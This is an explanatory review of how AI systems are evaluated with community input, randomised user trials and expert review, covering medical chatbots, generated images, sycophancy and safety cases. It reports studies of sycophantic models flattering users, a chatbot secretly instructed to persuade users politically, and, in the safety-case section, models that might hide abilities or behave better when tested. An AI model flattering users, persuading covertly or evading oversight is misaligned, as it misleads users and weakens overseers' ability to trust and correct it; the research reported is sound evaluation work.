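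The researchers' examples also influenced the questions. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites, and one about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy may have prompted a question about papaya leaves. The data workers were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had a university education. They know their languages and customs well, but they can't fully represent the low-income and rural patients whom many of the organisations serve.

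### Turning shared criteria into a checklist

A workshop can evaluate a few dozen pictures, but a developer may need to check thousands. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried to address this problem with written criteria. They held hour-long workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each community discussed pictures of two objects, such as a guide cane or the mridangam, a South Indian drum. The researchers then wrote a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object, and a picture passes only if it meets all of them.

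Participants knew things that a language model missed. GPT-4o's rubric for a braille notetaker required a visual display, which is useless to a blind person, and its rubric for the mridangam left out the black disc on the drumhead that gives the drum its tone. Participants also expressed preferences that could not be inferred from reference photographs. Braille notetakers can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and the blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille kind.

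The rubrics contain only what participants agreed on. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape, so the researchers left it out of the rubric. Leaving out disputed points makes the rubrics easier to apply, but it can remove a minority's objection before anyone scores a picture. Participants' verdicts conflicted on 33% of the workshop pictures. The rubrics, applied by hand, matched the majority verdict on more than 80% of them, but this is a lenient test because the rubrics came from discussions of the same pictures.

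When GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 50 new pictures of each object, it agreed with a human member of the team on 78% to 88% of them. But most of the pictures were bad, and a judge that rejected every one would have agreed with the human more often than GPT-4o did on four of the six objects, and equally often on a fifth. GPT-4o's usual mistake was to approve bad pictures. It passed 17% of the pictures of Kerala's snake boats, none of which met the human's standard.

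These rubrics cover single objects. A rubric for a Tamil wedding would need to cover dozens of objects, as well as people and rituals, and the groom's coat would be just one item.

### Training a model on one representative's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a method that needs no list of criteria. The researchers worked with three disability organisations: one in Kenya for people with visual impairments, one in Kenya for people of short stature, and one in the United States for people with dwarfism. Each organisation chose 400 real photographs that showed its members as they wished to be seen, and described what mattered in each. The researchers used 100 of the descriptions as prompts for three image models, which gave 300 pictures per community. A designated lead from the organisation rated each picture from 1 to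 5. The researchers trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-Multimodal, to predict the lead's ratings, and they call the trained model a Community Scorer.

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and had the same leads rate the results. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between each automatic score and the lead's ratings.

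| Automatic score | Visual impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore (a model that rates the match with the prompt) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 before training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Training clearly helped, since the improvement over untrained Phi-4 was statistically significant for all three communities. The scorers also did better than LLaVAScore, the best existing metric, every time, but none of these differences was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Each test used only 90 to 120 pictures, so a real advantage could easily have gone undetected.

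The scorer's performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, and it was unreliable for one community that supplied fewer. A group with little time could therefore end up with a poor scorer, and a developer who saw only the scores might not notice.

The scorers were still useful as filters. When the researchers kept only pictures with a predicted rating of at least 4, 20% to 50% of the pictures the leads considered bad got through, compared with 95% to 100% for untrained Phi-4. The scorers also filtered out 10% to 31% of the good pictures.

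The most obvious objection is that one person speaks for a whole community. The researchers reply that the leads had earned this authority. One of the Kenyan organisations, which represents more than 3,000 learners with visual impairments, began with a workshop for 16 people and then consulted more than 50 community members during visits to schools and colleges. This consultation is a good reason to trust the lead's priorities, but it doesn't show that other members would give the same ratings. The test can't show this either, because it compares the scorer with the person who trained it. Asking a dozen other members to rate the test pictures would be a simple check.

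One lead re-rated some pictures six months later, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. The scorer for that community reached only 0.24 against the lead's ratings, so the lead's inconsistency does not explain all of the scorer's errors. Some of the changes corrected oversights, such as a blindfold on a blind person or an implausible guide dog, which led the lead to lower the rating. A scorer trained on the first ratings would have learned these oversights too.

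The researchers chose a single overall rating because the leads found it hard to rank the faults. For example, they could not consistently say whether showing a disabled person as childlike was worse than leaving out the disability. An overall rating also lets people weigh a picture's strengths against its faults. The lead for visual impairment would rate a picture highly if it showed a learner using a braille device properly in an inclusive Kenyan classroom, even if the device was slightly wrong. The same picture might fail a rubric that requires every criterion to be met.

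But a developer who receives an overall rating of 2 can't tell whether the problem is the device, the classroom or the way other people treat the learner. Because the scorer rates one picture at a time, it could also give a 5 to each of a hundred pictures of bearded men and miss a fault like the beards.

### Labour and control

These methods require considerable effort from people who may already have little time or money. The disability organisations worked on their photographs and ratings for three to four months under paid contracts. The five Indian health organisations were not paid for their interviews, and the data workers earned 10 rupees per question and 20 per evaluation. For the workshops on cultural objects, Johnson and colleagues paid participants in the UK £75 and those in India 500 rupees (less than £5). The UK payment was more than 15 times larger, which is probably more than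 the difference in living costs would justify.

Looking at demeaning pictures can also be distressing, so before the disability leads rated anything, the researchers removed the most offensive pictures they could, such as those that gave a person with dwarfism pointed ears. This spared the leads, but as a result nobody knows how well the scorers handle the worst pictures.

Participants in *Back to the Communities* worried that companies would extract cultural knowledge and leave communities with no control over it. One suggested that models should refuse to depict a community that does not want its information used. *Terms of Care* (2026) describes a more limited form of control, in which three disability communities used modular terms to write licences for their own image collections. A licence can restrict who uses the photographs and for what purpose, but it does not oblige a developer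 to improve the images its models generate. Johnson and colleagues advise evaluators to tell participants beforehand that their work may not lead to better images.

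## Controlled studies of people using a model

People in a workshop can say whether a picture of them looks wrong, but some effects of a model appear only when somebody uses it. A patient may misunderstand correct advice, or a user may enjoy a flattering answer and then refuse to apologise to a friend. To measure these effects, researchers give people a model and compare them with similar people who use a different version or no model.

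The comparison is fair only if the groups are alike at the start. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker whose users could choose between a questionnaire and a chatbot. If the chatbot users were keener to see a doctor afterwards, the chatbot might have convinced them, or people with alarming symptoms might prefer to describe them in their own words. Random assignment avoids this problem because the groups then differ at the start only by chance. A control group, which gets an unmodified model or no model, shows what would have happened without the intervention. Many researchers also preregister their studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. Readers can then tell whether the researchers changed the plan to suit the data.

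### Medical advice for 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each patient might have.

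Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two medical scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers), or to a control group. The chatbot users did not know which model they had and had to consult it at least once per scenario. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

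All participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. They collected 600 responses per group and gave the same scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
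| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). On the course of action, the control group did not differ significantly from any of the chatbot groups. Bean and colleagues write on their website that people are "better off" not using chatbots, which fits the result for conditions but overstates the result for the course of action. Chatbots may still have affected that choice, because with 600 responses per group, the margin of error for the difference is nearly six percentage points in either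 direction, and somewhat more if a person's two responses tend to be alike.

The control group did not do well either. Judging by the odds ratio, fewer than half of its responses named a relevant condition. Across all four groups, participants chose the right course of action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

### Where the right answer got lost

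The models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with users. To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario, for example, never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

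Patients often don't know which details matter, so doctors ask about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague or misleading account and a description that a clinician can use. Most medical benchmarks start with such a description, so a high score is no evidence that a model can get the necessary facts out of a patient.

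The models also made mistakes. One gave a British participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two other people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of a bleed on the brain, so the different answers were partly reasonable, although the researchers treat them as inconsistent. The more serious fault was that GPT-4o recommended a dark room without first asking how the headache had started.

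The share of cases with a relevant condition fell by at least another 31 percentage points between the conversation and the user's final answer. Models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users had to decide which of these to list, and they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. They listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant.

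The counts come from all the conversations, but the explanations rely on the 30 transcripts, which can be hard to interpret. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two expert raters assessed how the models behaved in 12 of the Oxford conversations. When a model failed to respond, one rater took it for a technical fault and the other recorded it as hostile behaviour.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

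Bean and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted these results, an analysis they added after preregistration to help explain their findings. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but their scores on the questions about a condition were largely unrelated to how well people did with the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

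Some of this mismatch may be due to chance. There were only six questions on tinnitus, for example, so a single lucky guess would have raised that score by 17 points. Errors of this size would obscure a real relationship. But they cannot explain why users did so much worse than expected from the exam scores, since the exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons.

The researchers also tested whether simulated users could replace human participants. They had GPT-4o play the patient and told it to use everyday language, show no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms. It discussed each scenario ten times with each of the three models, then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both considerably higher than the human participants' results.

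The simulated patients were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. On scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the course of action, people scored only two to three points higher. The two groups' scores on naming conditions showed no relationship. The result for the course of action is a little less damning than it looks, because when one set of scores consists almost entirely of zeros and hundreds, the slope can be shallow even if both sets rank the scenarios in the same order.

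The simulation did reveal part of the problem. The success rate fell from 94.9% to 60.7% when a simulated patient was involved, which would have given a developer good reason to investigate. But the developer would still have underestimated the losses with real people and could not have told which scenarios would cause them the most trouble.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) argues for using simulated patients as a cheaper test before studies with people. In one test, junior doctors and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns for each. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, although the doctors used 40% fewer turns. The model that asked the fewest questions stopped after about five turns and was right in 25% of cases. A written exam would not reveal this kind of poor questioning. Simulated patients are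 less useful for predicting what real patients will do with advice, because they may follow good advice more reliably than real patients do.

Human studies need not be prohibitively expensive. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Most of the expense was probably the seven doctors' time and building and running the study. Data collection alone took nearly eight weeks, which is too long for a developer who wants to test every new version of a model.

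### How far the Oxford result carries

The participants were playing a role rather than acting on their own symptoms. They felt no pain or fear, so they may have made less effort than a worried patient would. But they could copy from a clear description by doctors, which a real patient doesn't have. Role-play alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because all four groups did it. It may still have been a greater handicap for the chatbot users, who had to pass the details on to a model, while the control group could reason directly from the text. A real patient can also easily answer a chatbot's question about exactly where it hurts, but a participant can answer only if the scenario includes that detail.

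The study measured choices on a form, not real decisions about whether to call an ambulance. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found a similar limitation in studies of whether people would use chatbots for diagnosis and follow their advice, which mostly recorded intentions. The Oxford scenarios also concerned common conditions that many people can recognise unaided, so chatbots might help more with rare ones.

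The three models are now out of date. Better medical knowledge alone would not have changed the result much, since even these models could nearly always name a relevant condition when given all the facts. But newer models might ask better questions or give clearer advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on judging how urgently patients needed care. They were right on average 63.6% of the time with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with prompts written the way a patient might write. An exam format can therefore make a model look worse than it is, the opposite of what happened in the Oxford study. However, this was a partial replication of a different study and had no human users, so it could not measure the effect of people leaving out symptoms or ignoring advice.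 Finding out how much the gap has narrowed would require repeating the Oxford experiment with newer models and members of the public.

The control group could use any source, including web search. This makes the result more useful to a health service that is considering a chatbot, because people with a worrying headache already have search engines. The objection that web search gave the control group an unfair advantage would matter if the question were whether a chatbot is better than nothing. The result also depends on the sources available when and where the study took place. The NHS website is a good source written for British patients, and a chatbot might compare better in a country without a similar site. AI-generated summaries of search results were still uncommon in 2024, but a control group today would probably read a good deal of AI-written advice.

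Trained users can get more out of a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions unaided and then with a language model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Part of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice. When doctors disagreed with the model, they accepted correct advice more often if it cited a source that supported its answer (77% of the time, against 34% without one), but they also resisted wrong advice much less often (35%, against 92%). The doctors themselves decided whether a source was supportive, and those who already liked an answer may have judged its sources more kindly. Even so, a benchmark that rewards citing sources would not show that citations can make a model's errors more convincing.

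### Flattering advice

In the Oxford study, people failed to benefit from advice that was often good. Advice can also do harm because people like it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

The researchers began by scoring the outputs of 11 models. One dataset contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one post by somebody who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained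 that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

An LLM judge counted the endorsements, so an automatic score can detect this kind of sycophancy. To test its effect on people, the researchers ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour or one that disapproved of it.

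Participants whose chatbot endorsed them felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75). In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. The effect on willingness to repair the relationship was at least about twice as large in these experiments, and the effect on feeling in the right was one and a half to two times as large. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

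Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic answers, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who relied on such ratings would pick the version that made users less likely to apologise, and training with a reward model fitted to those ratings would produce the same effect in the next version. People rated a reply lower when they were told it came from an AI system than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict about as much.

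The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. A neutral condition would have been hard to create, because readers often interpreted neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who became more convinced they were right may have been correct. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem if one accepts the Reddit community's verdict. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about when to apologise.

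### Emotional reliance on a chatbot

Some harms could take weeks to develop, and a single-session study would miss them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

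The trial detected no significant effect of the assigned voice or type of conversation on any of the four outcomes. But both the chatbot and the users behaved differently across the groups. An evaluator who had only the transcripts might therefore have concluded that some versions were riskier than others, which the participants' own reports did not support. However, each of the nine combinations had only about 109 people, so the trial could have missed small effects, and four weeks may be too short for large ones to develop.

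People who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This finding has attracted concern, but participants chose how much to chat, so the cause is unclear. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use a chatbot more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by giving some participants a daily limit.

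The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people more or less lonely. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a smaller five-week study from Microsoft, asked 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations and compared them with 60 others who used the internet and AI as usual. It found a significant increase in attachment to AI. Attachment is not necessarily harmful, but scoring each answer for warmth or accuracy would not reveal the increase.

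### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to promote a political position. Most evidence on how well this might work comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot that is openly trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a platform similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

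For 1,422 participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Another 1,106 participants used the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

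Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If support for a payment of $1,500 a month is treated as a vote, these effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect on attitudes was barely significant in the preregistered one-sided test, and the 1-point shift in votes was well within the margin of error (−1.6 to 3.7).

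The experiment mainly showed that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to persuade users. In everyday use, it brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and after five weeks only a third of that group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which they report as a departure from their registered plan. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. A developer who had only the results of an earlier test with 1,000 people might have expected a large effect, because the platform's two models had moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one conversation.

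The rarity of the covert arguments explained only part of their weaker effect. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

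Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, whereas they might have seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this comparison as causal, because the participants' own behaviour determined who was in that group. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

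Although the chatbot was restrained, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The groups did not differ detectably in their trust in the chatbot or the number of messages they sent, so a company that monitored only usage would have missed these reactions.

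An automatic score made the covert approach look better than it was. The researchers took 437 opening messages that had led to a covert argument, generated a new reply to each under an instruction to persuade openly, and scored the original and new replies with a reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. The difference came from the 253 pairs in which the new reply raised basic income, where the covert reply led by 0.76 standard deviations. In the other 184 pairs, the new reply did not raise the subject, and the scores did not differ detectably. Training on that reward would therefore favour covert persuasion over open persuasion, and would do little to steer a model from covert persuasion towards not persuading at all.

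Testing outputs is still the better way to discover a hidden instruction, since the instruction has to affect what the chatbot writes. Auditors could send the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers. Only a study of users can measure how far such a change moves opinion, and this one covered a single subject on which few Americans have firm views. The researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But a determined company could do more than add a discreet instruction. For example, it could train the model to persuade. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which may have put them on guard.

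## Expert review of model behaviour

Patients can say whether a chatbot's advice was clear, but they often can't tell whether it was right. Judging accuracy requires a specialist, such as a doctor for medical advice or a historian of dress for generated wedding pictures. Expert review takes four main forms.

| Form | What the experts do | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Grade answers against a rubric | A score for each answer |
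| Rubric writing | Set the criteria for a good answer, which an LLM judge then applies | A test for any number of models |
| Free probing | Use the system as they like and look for faults | A list of faults with examples |
| Safety-case review | Check the developer's whole argument that a system is safe | A verdict on the argument and its evidence |

### Scoring answers against a rubric

Williams and colleagues compared the ratings of the six Rwandan clinicians with those of LLM judges. The clinicians had originally rated the answers for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether language models could advise community health workers as well as local clinicians do.

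In the study, 101 health workers recorded 7,143 questions about typical patients. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the questions for reasons such as missing essential details. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered most of the rest, as did five models. The panel then rated the answers to a random sample of questions. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the panel could not settle its disagreements, leaving 506.

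All five models scored higher than the local clinicians. Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o had the highest averages, 4.49 and 4.48 out of 5. Gemini outscored the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, and by 0.38 to 1.10 depending on the criterion. The models that could work in Kinyarwanda scored about 0.15 points lower in that language but still outscored the clinicians.

Part of the gap reflects the length of the answers. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important, and Rutunda and colleagues think the raters favoured the models' longer, more structured answers. A health worker with a patient waiting might prefer three sentences. The clinicians were also paid about $4 to $5 an answer to write some 270 answers each for the study, and might have said more to a colleague on the phone.

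Williams and colleagues estimated that the same raters favoured answers by fellow clinicians, which seems to contradict this result. Their estimate presumably adjusts for other differences between the answers, such as length, whereas the 0.83-point gap is an unadjusted difference between averages.

The nurses' screening also helped the models. In the Oxford experiment, many conversations went wrong because the user left out a symptom and the chatbot did not ask about it. The models in the Rwandan study received complete questions and gave a single answer to each, so the panel could not observe this failure.

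For an evaluation OpenAI published in October 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses to conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. That could mean a kappa of about 0.5 or agreement no better than chance, depending on how many responses they called undesirable.

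Expert scoring is too expensive for routine monitoring. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each asked one question per working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the panel's fee.

### Writing the rubric

Experts can save time by writing down what a good answer needs and leaving the grading to a model. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, works this way. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped create the criteria for judging the replies. Each conversation has its own criteria, about ten on average. Meeting a criterion that describes something desirable adds up to 10 points, and meeting one that describes a fault subtracts up to 10. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total.

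Suppose a user reports a sudden, terrible headache, and a physician writes four criteria.

| Criterion (invented example) | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | 10 | Yes |
| Explains why a sudden onset matters | 5 | No |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which could worsen a bleed | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 of 18 possible points, or 28%. Without the aspirin, it would earn 13 points, or 72%. The weights matter as much as the criteria, since the same reply would score 50% if a physician gave the aspirin −4 instead of −8.

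Physicians still disagree when they are given specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyses 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 of the physicians on 34 criteria that are general enough to apply to many conversations. When two or more physicians applied the same criterion to the same reply, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians answered "yes" 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65% of cases. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.4.

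A written rubric also misses any danger that its authors did not think of.

### Probing a model freely

In free probing, often called red-teaming, experts choose their own prompts and follow up on anything that looks odd. A historian of dress who saw the sherwani at the Tamil wedding could ask for a Telugu and a Malayali wedding next to find out how far the fault extends.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. GPT-4o reads the patient's record while the clinician is filling it in. A green signal means no concerns, yellow offers advice, and red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing.

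Penda's clinical and technical staff tested the tool before its release and found a fault that no test of medical knowledge would reveal. When a clinician dismissed a red warning about one stage of the visit, the tool immediately checked the half-written notes for the next stage, found them incomplete and issued another red warning. The staff also found that the tool kept requiring details of the patient's history that were reasonable but unrealistic for a busy clinic. After the release, they watched clinicians at work and found that advice arrived too late because the system slowed down when many people used it at once.

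Testers who probe a model freely can find faults but can't show how common those faults are, because they deliberately look for them. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, especially if the testers had only a few days. A tester's unease can also be hard to weigh against good scores, as it was for OpenAI before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Developers can make the findings more useful by turning each fault into a test for later versions.

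### Reviewing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm. Its eight main claims include that the models are probably not hiding any strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds.

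A reviewer has to check how the claims fit together as well as whether each is true. Anthropic's claim that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four lines of evidence. Two support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they are largely independent, but not if one error could undermine them all, a problem that also limits juries of LLM judges. For example, a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could mislead Anthropic in several ways at once, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument.

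METR, which evaluates the dangers of advanced AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reassurance may not last long, because the argument from limited capability weakens as models become more capable.

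The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reviewer with only the public version would probably have been too reassured. They based their review on the report alone, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to independent evaluators. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but Anthropic could have kept a damning review from the public.

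METR had more access for another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), on the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

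Access to unpublished material did not always lead METR to agree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report using such material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Anthropic had also shared unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). These reviews cover different models and dangers, so comparing them can't show how much difference access makes. A better test would give one team the public version of a report and another team all the material.

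Doctors can compare a diagnosis with a laboratory test. Safety-case reviewers have less to go on, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. METR's verdict that the risk was low is therefore an informed opinion that nobody can yet check against outcomes. This is a strong reason to publish the evidence, as Cotra urges, so that other experts can form their own opinions.

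### When experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. A doctor might overlook a dangerous combination of drugs, and would change the rating if a colleague pointed it out. In other cases, both doctors have good reasons. One might refer a patient to a hospital an hour away, while another, who knows that the patient can't afford the journey, starts treatment at once.

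The HealthBench data offer some clues about whether physicians disagree more often because of considered opinions or momentary lapses. Which physician gave the verdict accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case and mixes considered opinions with lapses. To separate them, researchers could ask the same physicians to mark the same replies again a few weeks later. A physician who reverses a verdict without a new reason probably made a mistake one of the two times.

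Missing information was one identifiable cause of disagreement among physicians. The odds of a split verdict were 2.55 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context as when it was clear, but they hardly changed when medical knowledge itself was uncertain (1.01 times). Perhaps physicians can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty, but fill in missing facts differently. One might picture a healthy adult and another a frail one. An evaluator could reduce such disagreement by adding the patient's age and medical history. The gain would be modest, because these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

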